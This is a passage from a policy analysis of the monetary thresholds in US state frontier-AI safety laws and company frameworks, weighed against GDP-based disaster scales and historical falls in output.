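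The penalties also depend little on the size of the loss. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, lists California's maximum as $1 million per violation. A company that concealed a $1 billion incident could therefore face a penalty equal to 0.1% of the damage, although victims might still sue under other laws.

### New York before and after alignment

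New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or "at least one billion dollars of damages to rights in money or property".

The Act's list of causes was shorter than California's and had no separate category for models that evade control. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor. That person's conduct also had to be a foreseeable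 and probable consequence of those activities that the developer could reasonably have prevented.

A large developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm under this narrow definition. New York's $1 billion threshold thus served the same purpose as the $500 million threshold in California's vetoed bill. A developer that broke the rules faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

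Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on deployment. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and also excludes falls in the value of equity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and that enforcement will not begin until January 2027.

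The dollar threshold barely changed, from "at least" $1 billion to "more than" $1 billion. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, which makes it easier to reach, although Gluck, comparing California's law with the original RAISE Act, calls California's threshold the higher of the two.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, which is less time than California allows. For a purely financial loss, a developer may need to believe that the damage exceeds $1 billion before the 72-hour period begins. Victims of a large cyberattack can take weeks to add up their losses, so the short deadline may not produce early reports of the costliest incidents.

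### Two uses of $1 billion in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. But the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further in its duties by requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement from SB 53.

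Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would use the same sum for nearly the opposite purpose, to limit developers' liability. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defines critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages to rights in property. Developers would not be liable for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol.

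SB 3444 would protect a careless developer that met these conditions from liability for a $1.1 billion loss but not for a $900 million one. Lowering the threshold would make SB 315 stricter, because developers would have to plan for smaller disasters, but it would make SB 3444 more lenient, because developers would escape liability for more of them. Whether $1 billion is too high or too low therefore depends on what the law does to a developer above that threshold.

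### Reasons for the sums

Legislators have published little about why they chose these figures. The original RAISE Act states the $1 billion threshold without explanation. The findings in the amended version include the state's reasons for wanting transparency and early incident reports. They also call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but do not connect that scale to $1 billion.

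The September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection comes closest to explaining California's figure. Committee staff cite the working group's advice about marginal risk and then write that "to that end" the bill defines catastrophic risk as it does. They then argue that each listed capability once required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making one.

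This argument supports the list of causes, and it would work equally well with a threshold of $100 million or $10 billion. The passage also does not explain why the death threshold fell from 100 to 50 while the dollar threshold stayed the same. It describes the damage as "damage to rights in money or property", which is the earlier draft's wording, although the same document gives the new wording a few pages before.

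The staff said more about how large a company should be for the law to cover it. In July they proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and in September they listed its increase to $500 million among the changes made in response to opponents. Companies have reason to care about the revenue threshold because it determines whether the strictest duties apply to them. The $1 billion threshold has no such immediate effect on anyone, which may be why it attracted less argument.

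New York amended its law to match California's, and Illinois later adopted nearly the same definition, so the three states' agreement on $1 billion is weak evidence that the sum is right. Uniform definitions do help companies, which can prepare one risk assessment instead of three.

The figure is also hard to update because no reason was stated for it, which leaves no original calculation to revise. None of the three definitions adjusts it for inflation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk". In New York and Illinois, the agencies that oversee the laws can recommend any change, including a new sum, in their annual reports, the first of which are due in 2028 and 2029.

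### What companies mean by severe harm

OpenAI has used a far larger figure. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the "hundreds of billions of dollars". The first version, from December 2023, included a similar sum in its definition of catastrophic risk but gave no number for deaths. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, also gave hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of catastrophe.

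The lowest natural reading of "hundreds of billions" is $200 billion, which is 200 times the figure in SB 53, and the highest is about $900 billion. OpenAI and an outside critic could disagree about whether a predicted loss between those amounts was severe, and the 2025 framework includes no calculation to settle the question.

The comparison with SB 53 is also inexact, because economic damage is a broader category than damage to property. In the hypothetical power outage, the direct loss was $8 billion, and including the first year's shortfall in output raised the total to $28 billion. The difference in definition can therefore explain a factor of three or four, but not a factor of 200.

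The difference in purpose explains more of the gap. OpenAI's definition helps determine which capabilities need its strongest safeguards, whereas SB 53 mainly determines what companies must assess and disclose. It makes sense to disclose a risk of losing $1 billion and to keep the strictest measures for much larger losses. But a large developer under SB 53 cannot substitute its own definition for the legal one. Its published framework must address incidents of just over $1 billion, even if its internal policy concentrates on losses of $200 billion.

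Elon Musk's xAI chose a figure close to those in the state bills. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 referred to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. These numbers match the July draft of SB 53, though xAI may not have taken them from there.

Google DeepMind has written about "severe harm" without attaching a sum to it. Reviewers of one of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, found no definition of the term and had to construct their own. Without a definition, a claim that a model is unlikely to cause severe harm is almost impossible to check, because a model might be very unlikely to cause $200 billion of damage and still quite likely to cause $1 billion.

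The top severity level in a 2026 expert study from MIT begins at $100 billion. That is half the lowest reading of OpenAI's figure and 100 times the figure in SB 53, so it is proportionally closer to OpenAI's threshold than to the states'.

### The sums as shares of GDP

The largest of these figures is at least 400 times the smallest, but all of them are below 5% of American GDP. Even $900 billion would be only 2.8%. The percentages in the table use the same 2026 GDP projections as before, $31.8 trillion for the United States and $126.3 trillion for the world. They don't account for differences in what each definition counts as loss.

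| Rule or policy | Status | Sum | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | $500 million | 0.0016% | 0.0004% |
| SB 53, California | Signed in September 2025 | $1 billion | 0.0031% | 0.0008% |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed in December 2025, enforced from January 2027 | $1 billion | 0.0031% | 0.0008% |
| SB 315, Illinois | Signed in July 2026, in effect from January 2027 | $1 billion | 0.0031% | 0.0008% |
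| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Version of August 2025 | $1 billion | 0.0031% | 0.0008% |
| MIT expert study, top level | Published in 2026 | $100 billion | 0.31% | 0.08% |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version of April 2025 | $200 billion to $900 billion | 0.63% to 2.8% | 0.16% to 0.71% |

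## Choosing between a dollar figure and a share of GDP

The same dollar loss is a much larger share of the economy in the small island state from the earlier table than in the United States. A share of GDP adjusts for the size of the economy, so it is a sensible way to define a national catastrophe, but it works badly as a lower limit for critical harm.

### The capacity argument

The case for a share of GDP rests on what a state can cope with:

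1. A loss is a catastrophe for a country when it exceeds the state's power to respond.
2. A state's power to respond grows with its economy.
3. The limit should therefore grow with the economy too, as a fixed percentage of GDP does.

The first premise fits the ordinary idea of a national catastrophe, and some governments already use it. Australian officials use the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *National Emergency Risk Assessment Guidelines* (2020) to compare fires, floods and other emergencies. One of the guidelines' tests for a catastrophe is whether "governing bodies are unable to deliver their core functions". But the guidelines keep that test separate from economic loss, because an event that causes little economic loss can do great damage to public services. For example, a destroyed telephone exchange in a rural region may cost little to replace, but the loss of internet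 access can disrupt banking, food supplies and emergency services.

British planners also assess public services directly. After COVID-19, they added a measure of the government's ability to deliver services, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). They have since raised their rating for a water supply failure to "catastrophic". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes this to new analysis of the effects on essential services and doesn't mention a change in cost. A share of GDP is therefore only a proxy for what the first premise describes. An AI-assisted attack on emergency call centres could overwhelm a government at a cost far below 5% of GDP.

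The second premise is loosely true, since a larger economy gives the state more to tax and borrow against, and more repair crews and hospitals. But the conclusion holds only if the state's power grows in proportion to GDP, which is a much stronger claim. Two countries could each have a GDP of $500 billion, with one government collecting 40% of GDP in revenue and the other 12%. A $25 billion loss would be 5% of GDP in both, but 12.5% of revenue in the first and about 42% in the second.

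Small countries might need a lower percentage because a single blackout can cover the whole country, while a large country can send crews from regions that still have power. But foreign governments can replace much of what a small country loses, which they could never do for the United States, and that is a reason to give small countries a higher percentage. The capacity argument shows that a national catastrophe involves a much larger sum in a large economy than in a small one, but not that every country should have the same percentage, or what that percentage should be.

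### Counting people instead of economies

Equal losses to people matter equally wherever they live, but a GDP-share threshold seems to treat them differently. Suppose criminals use an AI system to steal $10,000 from each of 100,000 people, for a total of $1 billion. That is far above 5% of GDP in the island state and far below it in the United States, though the harm to each victim is no smaller in a larger country.

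This is a good objection to using a share of GDP as the only test of harm. It is weaker against the capacity argument, which concerns a further harm, the loss of the police, hospitals and banks that victims rely on. Those services would still be working afterwards in the United States, but might not be in the island state.

A dollar threshold doesn't treat people equally either. A poor country of 100 million people and a rich one of 5 million could each have a GDP of $500 billion. A $25 billion loss, spread evenly, would cost $250 per person in the poor country and $5,000 per person in the rich one. The two losses are equal under both kinds of threshold, although the one in the poor country affects twenty times as many people, who have far less to fall back on. A rule-maker who wants to protect people equally would do better to count how many lose a large part of their income or savings.

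### Losses that a rich country can absorb

If 5% of GDP were the only threshold, an attack on the United States would have to cost about $1.59 trillion to count as critical harm. A $500 billion attack would not count, even though it would cost as much as Lukosiute and colleagues' central estimate for a year of cybercrime worldwide.

Defenders of a share of GDP can point out that large economies routinely survive losses that sound enormous. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, government scientists counted 14 disasters in the United States in 2018 that each cost more than $1 billion, and 27 in 2024. That is about one every two weeks in 2024, too often for each to count as a national catastrophe.

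But a victim's ability to recover is a weak excuse for whoever caused the loss. A driver who wrecks a millionaire's car still has to pay for it, and the duty to take care doesn't shrink as the victim gets richer. So the frequency of billion-dollar disasters doesn't justify an AI developer ignoring a $1 billion risk. This objection to using a share of GDP seems decisive for the lower limit.

### Regional disasters in national figures

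If two countries, each with a GDP of $500 billion, merged, a 5% threshold would rise from $25 billion to $50 billion. A $30 billion loss in one half would no longer count as a national catastrophe, even though people there would lose just as much. The capacity argument justifies this result if the undamaged half pays to rebuild the other, but governments don't always move money to where the damage is.

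The EU Solidarity Fund, which helps European countries pay for disaster recovery, has separate criteria for national and regional disasters. Floods in Liguria, in north-western Italy, caused €722 million of damage in October 2011. This was only 20.43% of Italy's national threshold, so officials assessed the application under the regional criteria (European Commission, 2013). The regional test now requires direct damage above 1.5% of the region's GDP. Romania applied under it after floods in May 2025 that caused an estimated €573.59 million of damage, according to the European Commission.

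Australian assessors measure loss against the gross product of the area they are studying, which may be the nation, a state or a single locality. This lets them identify local disasters, but the result then depends on where they draw the boundary. In a town that produces $50 million a year, a $3 million warehouse fire is a loss equal to 6% of its gross product. A rule with legal consequences should fix the areas in advance, as the EU does by using official statistical regions.

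Regions are also an awkward unit for measuring AI harm, which may spread through shared software instead of within a geographic area. An attack on a program that most dental practices use could close practices across a country without doing much damage in any one region. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience has a second economic test that would suit such a case better. Under that test, the failure of a significant industry is catastrophic whatever the industry's share of GDP.

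### The Australian and British scales

The Australian guidelines have five levels of economic loss. Each is ten times larger than the one below, because the consequences of emergencies range over several orders of magnitude. Assessors add lost assets to lost economic activity and compare the total with the area's gross product. The percentages are the same as in the Institute's 2015 edition.

The table shows the sums of money calculated from these percentages for three economies. The guidelines use South Australia as a worked example, with a gross state product of A$80 billion.

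| Level | Loss above | United States ($31.8 trillion) | Mid-sized economy ($500 billion) | South Australia (A$80 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 4% | $1.27 trillion | $20 billion | A$3.2 billion |
| Major | 0.4% | $127 billion | $2 billion | A$320 million |
| Moderate | 0.04% | $12.7 billion | $200 million | A$32 million |
| Minor | 0.004% | $1.27 billion | $20 million | A$3.2 million |
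| Insignificant | Below 0.004% | Less than $1.27 billion | Less than $20 million | Less than A$3.2 million |

On this scale, a loss just over SB 53's $1 billion threshold would be "insignificant" for the United States. But Australian officials use the scale to decide which emergencies a government should prepare for first, not which risks a private company has to examine.

British planners measure economic loss in fixed sums. The 2023 National Risk Register used a scale from millions of pounds at level 1 to tens of billions at level 5, which the government calls catastrophic. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) used the same scale, and the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, seems to keep it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" cyberattack on data centres or water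 systems would cost up to hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches level 3 in the older editions.

The British scale reaches its top level at a much smaller loss than Australia's. Britain's economy is roughly £3 trillion, so the lowest sum that fits "tens of billions", £10 billion, is 0.33% of GDP. Australia's 4% would be £120 billion in an economy of that size, twelve times as much. The two governments therefore use "catastrophic" for very different losses, although their institutions are similar.

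The British register covers only one country, so its scale doesn't have to work for both large and small economies. At any given moment, a fixed sum also equals some share of British GDP, so the register's use of fixed sums does not imply a rejection of GDP shares. The two approaches give different results only as the economy grows or when someone applies the same sums abroad. If Australian officials used the British scale in pounds for a small Pacific state, they could rate the loss of its entire yearly output as only "significant".

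### The EU Solidarity Fund

The EU defines a major natural disaster using both a fixed sum and a share of national income. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2012/2002* (2002), which created the Solidarity Fund, remains in force with amendments. Under the current consolidated text (European Union, 2020), a natural disaster is "major" if it causes direct damage of more than €3 billion in 2011 prices or more than 0.6% of the country's gross national income (GNI), the total income of its residents. The European Commission's *EU Solidarity Fund* (2024) states that "the lower amount applies."

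According to the European Commission's *European Union Solidarity Fund Annual Report 2012* (2013), the 0.6% share set the 2012 threshold at €211 million for Bulgaria, €1.71 billion for Austria and €2.16 billion for Belgium. The fixed sum, €3 billion in 2002 prices, had risen with prices to €3.607 billion. It applied to countries with a GNI above about €601 billion, such as Italy, because 0.6% of their GNI was more than the fixed sum. Without the share, Bulgaria would have needed a disaster costing more than 10% of its national income to qualify.

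The fund's thresholds are well below any plausible level for a national catastrophe, which makes sense for an aid scheme. Its 0.6% threshold falls in the lower part of Australia's "major" band, although the EU counts only direct damage. The fund covers natural disasters and public health emergencies, so a cyberattack would not qualify however much it cost.

The European Commission has also had to decide what counts as a single event, as anyone who adds up losses from AI must. It counts similar events within a short period as one if they have the same origin or affect the same area (European Commission, 2012). It treated two earthquakes and hundreds of aftershocks in northern Italy in 2012 as one disaster, with €13.274 billion of damage (European Commission, *Annexes to COM(2013)856*, 2013).

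Someone other than the claimant should also check the loss. After floods that killed 232 people, Spain estimated its direct damage at €20.28 billion, and the European Commission accepted €18.08 billion. Both figures were far above Spain's threshold of €3.96 billion, so the disagreement didn't affect the outcome. But the €2.2 billion gap was more than half the threshold, and in a smaller disaster the same gap could have determined whether the loss met the threshold.

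### Harm that crosses borders

A share of GDP is incomplete until the rule specifies whose GDP. A worm that spreads from one country to another could be trivial or catastrophic depending on the answer. In this invented case, it causes $25.1 billion of damage in three countries:

| Where the loss falls | Loss | GDP | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $20 billion | $31.8 trillion | 0.06% |
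| Mid-sized economy | $5 billion | $500 billion | 1% |
| Small island state | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| All three together | $25.1 billion | $32.3 trillion | 0.08% |

Pooling the three economies hides the island's disaster almost completely. Using the GDP of the developer's home country would be no better, since most frontier developers are American and nearly every foreign loss would look negligible against US GDP. A third option is to ignore losses abroad. The 2023 British register came close to this by focusing mainly on domestic effects, even of events overseas. That is reasonable for a government planning its own emergency services, but not for a rule about products that people use worldwide.

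For a national catastrophe, it is best to compare each country's loss with its own GDP. The Solidarity Fund similarly lets a country seek help for damage from a disaster that began in a neighbouring state. For critical harm, it is simpler to add up the losses in every country and compare the total with a dollar threshold. Losses from the worm would then exceed a $1 billion threshold, and nobody would have to decide which GDP to divide by.

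### GDP, national income or state revenue

GDP and GNI are usually close, but they differ where foreign companies make large profits. If foreign owners receive $100 billion of a $500 billion GDP and residents earn nothing abroad, GNI is $400 billion, and a 5% threshold falls from $25 billion to $20 billion. GNI better indicates what the country could pay for repairs. GDP is better known and suits losses measured in output, since a blackout also stops production in foreign-owned factories.

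Government revenue fits the capacity argument best, because it is money the government controls. But a government could lower its threshold by cutting taxes, and in a federal country drafters would have to decide whether to include state and city revenue. GDP seems the best choice for an international rule, with revenue as a second check for countries whose governments collect unusually little.

### The year and the exchange rate

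The Commission used 2022 GNI figures for its 2024 thresholds and 2010 figures for its 2012 thresholds. Using an earlier year's figure lets everyone know the threshold before a disaster happens. GDP in the year of the event would be a poor choice, because the event may reduce it. If a crisis cuts GDP from $500 billion to $450 billion, a 5% threshold drops from $25 billion to $22.5 billion just as people are arguing about whether the loss exceeds it. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience says more generally that settling the criteria at the start keeps later findings from skewing them.

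Basing a threshold on GDP from two years earlier does little harm when prices are stable. But in a country where prices double every year, such a threshold, if set in local currency, would be worth about a quarter of what drafters intended. Drafters can avoid this by adjusting the old GDP figure for inflation.

A loss in one country can be expressed as a share of GDP without converting currencies, because both figures can be in the local currency, such as pesos. Conversion is needed only when the rule adds losses from several countries or compares them with a dollar sum. Drafters then have to choose between market exchange rates and purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices of many goods and services in poorer countries.

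Market exchange rates suit a loss threshold better than purchasing power parity, because countries buy replacement transformers and servers on world markets, and repay foreign debts, at market rates. Purchasing power parity does give a fairer picture of living standards. Averaging the market rate over a year would keep a brief currency crisis from changing the result. Mixing the two methods is the worst option. If a country's GDP is $500 billion at market rates and $1.25 trillion at purchasing power parity, a $25 billion loss at market rates is 5% of the first figure but only 2% of the second.

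### Indexing a dollar sum

A fixed sum loses value as prices rise. At 2% inflation, $1 billion in 20 years will buy what about $673 million buys today, so a law that never adjusts its threshold covers smaller and smaller losses. Drafters can prevent this by linking the sum to prices or to economic growth. After 20 years, a $1 billion threshold would be about $1.49 billion if linked to 2% inflation, and about $2.19 billion if linked to a GDP growing by 4% a year before adjusting for inflation.

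A dollar threshold that grows in line with GDP is always the same share of GDP. That suits a national catastrophe, because a larger economy can cope with larger losses. The lower limit is better linked to prices, so that it keeps covering losses of the same real size. If it were linked to GDP and AI raised US growth to 10% a year, a $1 billion threshold would reach about $6.7 billion after 20 years, and developers' duties would loosen because their products had succeeded.

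The EU adjusts its fixed sum for inflation. Spain's 2025 threshold of €3.96 billion is €3 billion in 2011 prices, raised by 32% for 14 years of inflation. The base year also affects the real value of the threshold. The European Commission (2011) calculated that €3 billion in 2002 prices was worth €3.536 billion in 2011, so when legislators later replaced "2002 prices" with "2011 prices" and kept the €3 billion, they cut the real threshold by about 15%.

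### Taking the lower of a sum and a share

A combined rule like the EU's can be written as:

T = the lower of A and s × GDP

Here T is the threshold, A is a fixed sum and s is a share of GDP. T equals the share of GDP in countries with a GDP below A ÷ s, and the fixed sum in countries with a GDP above that. If A is $10 billion and s is 1%, for example, the switch happens at a GDP of $1 trillion.

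| Economy | 1% of GDP | Threshold with "lower" | Which part binds | Threshold with "higher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $318 billion | $10 billion (0.03% of GDP) | Fixed sum | $318 billion (1% of GDP) |
| Mid-sized economy | $5 billion | $5 billion (1% of GDP) | Share | $10 billion (2% of GDP) |
| Small island state | $10 million | $10 million (1% of GDP) | Share | $10 billion (1,000% of GDP) |

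If the threshold is the lower of the two figures, the fixed sum ensures that huge losses in a rich country count, and the share of GDP ensures that smaller losses count in countries for which $10 billion would be ruinous. Using the higher figure removes both protections. The American threshold would be 32 times larger, and the island state would have to lose ten years' output before its loss counted.

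Drafters could make this mistake without writing the word "higher". A rule that covers losses "above $10 billion and 1% of GDP" applies only to losses that exceed both amounts, so the higher amount is the threshold. Changing "and" to "or" makes the lower amount the threshold, but the safest wording states that the lower amount applies. In a liability shield such as Illinois's SB 3444, drafters should choose the higher amount.

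The combined rule can't define a national catastrophe, because a $10 billion loss is only 0.03% of American GDP. A share of GDP alone is better for that purpose. The combined rule suits duties that should apply to serious losses in countries of any size, but it is difficult for developers who release a model worldwide. If the rule applies separately to every country, the smallest country's threshold becomes the limit in practice, and a developer would have to plan for any incident that could cost the island state $10 million, which could include ordinary online fraud.

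Adding a minimum of $50 million would help. It would raise the island's threshold to 5% of its GDP and leave the other two unchanged. But for a state with a GDP of $100 million, the same minimum would be half a year's output, so the rule would exclude some of the places least able to cope. A regulator could cover them with the Australian test of whether the government can still deliver its core functions, which doesn't depend on a sum of money.

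## Whether 5% of GDP is the right mark for a national catastrophe

A share of GDP defines a national catastrophe better than a fixed sum does, and 5% is a reasonable mark for output that a country fails to produce in a single year. It is too low for output lost over five years, and much too low for destroyed buildings and machines.

### The origin of the figure

The 5% benchmark doesn't appear to have a well-known published source. The AI laws and company policies compared earlier all use fixed sums. So does MIT FutureTech, whose top level of economic harm runs from $100 billion to more than $10 trillion. A loss of 5% of American GDP falls within that range, but so does a loss nearly sixteen times smaller.

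Definitions of natural disasters are not a source for the 5% figure either. *Definition of Catastrophe* (Papanikolaou and Dequae, 2015), written for a European insurance group, compares about a dozen of them. Only one, from the international disaster database EM-DAT, uses a share of national income. It classes a disaster as "significant" if it causes damage of at least 1% of a country's yearly gross national product, kills at least 100 people, or affects at least 1% of the population. The American insurance industry's working definition of a catastrophe starts far lower, at $25 million of insured losses.

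Other definitions describe a country's condition without giving a percentage. The United Nations refers to losses that exceed a society's ability to cope with its own resources. Rauch, in *Natural catastrophes*, writes that a catastrophe is "great" when the affected region clearly cannot help itself. The usual signs are thousands of deaths, hundreds of thousands of people made homeless, or losses that are exceptional given the country's economic circumstances. Like a share of GDP, the last sign relates losses to the country's economy, but it has no fixed threshold.

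The nearest official figure is Australia's 4%, which applies to assets and output together. Related research uses 5% for yearly spending on AI safety and for the share of a country's capital that a flood destroys, but neither is a threshold for lost GDP. Someone may have argued for 5% in less prominent work, but a rule-maker can't treat it as an established standard and has to ask whether it separates losses that strain a country from losses that it can absorb.

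### Falls in output since 1870

Barro and Ursúa (2008), in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870*, collected yearly figures for GDP per head in 36 countries up to 2006. They found 152 falls of at least 10% between a peak and the next low point. The average fall was 21% and took three and a half years. They also found 95 such falls in consumer spending per head in the 24 countries where they had good data on it.

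The table gives some of their results for rich countries. The years are those of the low points, which sometimes differ between the two measures.

| Country and year | Change in GDP per head | Change in consumer spending per head |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1921 | −12% | −16% |
| United States, 1933 | −29% | −21% |
| United States, 1947 | −16% | −0.1% |
| United Kingdom, 1918 | +2% | −17% |
| United Kingdom, 1943 | +1% | −17% |
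| Spain, 1937–38 | −31% | −46% |
| Germany, 1945–46 | −74% | −41% |
| Finland, 1993 | −12% | −14% |

A loss of 5% looks modest compared with the Great Depression, which reduced American GDP per head by nearly six times as much, or the collapse of Germany at the end of the Second World War, which was worse still.

This doesn't mean that the mark for a national catastrophe should be 10%. Barro and Ursúa chose their cut-off to study why shares have earned so much more than government bills over the long run, not to find the smallest loss that would overwhelm a country. An earlier study by Barro had used 15%. Lowering it to 10% brought in many more events but made only a moderate difference to what they wanted to explain.

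The wartime figures also show that GDP can be a poor measure of hardship. British households cut their spending by 17% in each world war, but GDP rose slightly because the government was buying weapons. In the United States, GDP per head fell by 16% after the Second World War, probably because the army was demobilising, but households barely reduced their spending. A threshold based on GDP alone would miss the hardship in Britain and could treat the return of peace in the United States as a catastrophe. After an AI-assisted attack, emergency government spending could hold up GDP while households went without, so consumer spending is a useful second check.

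More recent crises are much closer to 5%. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic. Kelly's Cambridge Judge Business School presentation puts the loss from the financial crisis of 2007 to 2012 at $18.1 trillion. That averages $3.6 trillion a year, or roughly 6% of world GDP if world GDP was about $60 trillion at the time. On these estimates, the financial crisis would count as a catastrophe for the world economy, while the pandemic would fall just short of the threshold in the United States.

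The attacks of 11 September 2001 would fall far short of the 5% mark. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, puts their cost at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost output. That is 0.5% of this year's American GDP, although it was a larger share of GDP in 2001. Most Americans would still call the attacks a national catastrophe. A 5% mark can identify only economic catastrophes, so a rule would need separate tests for deaths and for the breakdown of government.

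### How often output falls 5% short

Barro and Ursúa measure falls from an earlier peak. A 5% shortfall from the expected path is more common than a 5% fall from a peak, because in an economy expected to grow by 2%, it means a drop of only about 3% from the year before (1.02 × 0.95 = 0.969).

Barro and Ursúa's data on yearly growth give a rough idea of how unusual such a shortfall is. Between 1948 and 2006, the standard deviation of yearly growth in GDP per head averaged 2.8 percentage points in 21 OECD countries and 4.4 points in 11 others. The next table shows how often growth would fall short of its average by a given amount if it followed a normal distribution.

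| Shortfall in one year | OECD countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36% of years | 41% of years |
| 2 points | 24% of years | 32% of years |
| 5 points | 4% of years | 13% of years |
| 10 points | 0.02% of years | 1% of years |

The bottom row is certainly too low for OECD countries. Real economies have more extreme years than a normal distribution predicts, and Barro and Ursúa's tests rejected that distribution for 28 of 32 countries over the whole period since 1870. The rows for 1 and 2 points are more reliable, and they are a strong reason not to use such small percentages. A typical rich country falls 2 points short of its average growth about once every four years, so investigators could not tell from the national accounts whether an AI incident had caused a loss of that size.

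Counts of falls from a peak suggest a similar frequency for losses of 5%. Barro and Ursúa found that a fall of at least 15% began in about 1.9% of normal years, and a fall of at least 10% in 3.7%. If lowering the cut-off to 5% nearly doubled the frequency again, falls of at least 5% would begin in about 7% of years, or once in 14 years. This is only a guess, because their count stops at 10%. Their count also includes both world wars. In the OECD countries after the Second World War, they found only six falls of 10% or more, or about one per country every 210 years.

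A loss of 5% is therefore unusual in a rich country but much less so in a poor one. *Output Drops and the Shocks That Matter* (Mauro and Becker, 2006) likewise found that drops in output were more frequent in less developed countries over the past century. The case for keeping the same percentage in these countries seems stronger than the case for raising it, even though more events will exceed it. A higher percentage would reserve the label of catastrophe for unusual events, but people who have lived through several crises aren't better able to withstand the next one, and their savings may be gone.

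### Floods in a model of Austria

A second way to test the figure is to look for a breakpoint, a size of loss beyond which an economy stops coping. Poledna, Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues (2018), in *When does a disaster become a systemic event?*, searched for one by simulating floods in Austria. Their model represents the country's individual people, companies and public bodies as about 10 million agents across 64 industries. They fitted it to Austria's economy in 2013, simulated a flood at the start of 2014 that destroyed homes, firms and infrastructure, and followed the consequences for several years. They ran 50 simulations to see how much the results varied.

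Moderate floods did little harm to total output. A flood of the size Austria would expect once in 250 years destroyed 1.2% of the capital stock, the value of the country's buildings, machines and infrastructure. Rebuilding raised GDP to about 0.5 percentage points above its expected path in the second year, but GDP later settled about 0.8 points below that path. A once-in-1,500-years flood destroyed 10% of the capital stock and cut growth by about 5 points in the first year. A temporary boom followed, but in the long run total GDP growth was about 1.7 points lower than it would have been without the flood.

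Poledna and colleagues then varied the size of the flood to find out where rebuilding stopped helping. In the second year, the boost to growth began to level off when the flood had destroyed about 2.4% of the capital stock, and it peaked at 3% to 4%. In the third year, it peaked at about 5%. They describe this as the point where the economy loses its resilience and the disaster becomes systemic, because builders, lenders and the government can't increase their efforts further.

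These percentages are easy to misread as shares of GDP. One of the paper's captions even describes them that way, although the text refers throughout to the capital stock. The conversion is:

Loss as a share of GDP = share of capital destroyed × (capital stock ÷ GDP)

A capital stock of three times yearly GDP is a reasonable assumption for a rich country. The table also gives results for lower and higher ratios.

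| Turning point in the model | Capital is 2.5 × GDP | Capital is 3 × GDP | Capital is 4 × GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% of capital | 6% of GDP | 7.2% of GDP | 9.6% of GDP |
| 3% to 4% of capital | 7.5% to 10% of GDP | 9% to 12% of GDP | 12% to 16% of GDP |
| 5% of capital | 12.5% of GDP | 15% of GDP | 20% of GDP |

All of these are above 5% of GDP. If the capital stock is three times GDP, assets worth 5% of GDP are only 1.7% of that stock, which is closer to the 250-year flood than to any real breakdown. Even at the highest turning point, where the benefit of rebuilding is greatest, GDP that year is still above its expected path. The model therefore does not support a mark of 5% of GDP for destroyed assets, and something like 15% would fit it better.

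The model gives more support to 5% as a measure of lost output. Growth fell by 5 percentage points in one year only when the flood destroyed capital worth about 30% of GDP (again at a ratio of 3). Austria would expect a flood that large about once in 1,500 years. A loss of that size also raised the unemployment rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, even though rebuilding created work.

Still, a flood in one small country is an imperfect guide to an AI-assisted attack. An attack on payment systems might stop production everywhere without destroying any buildings, so a shortage of builders would not slow the recovery. Output could return quickly once the systems worked again, or the disruption could last longer because engineers didn't know which systems to trust. We can't tell from the Austrian model which of these would happen.

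### Insured and uninsured losses

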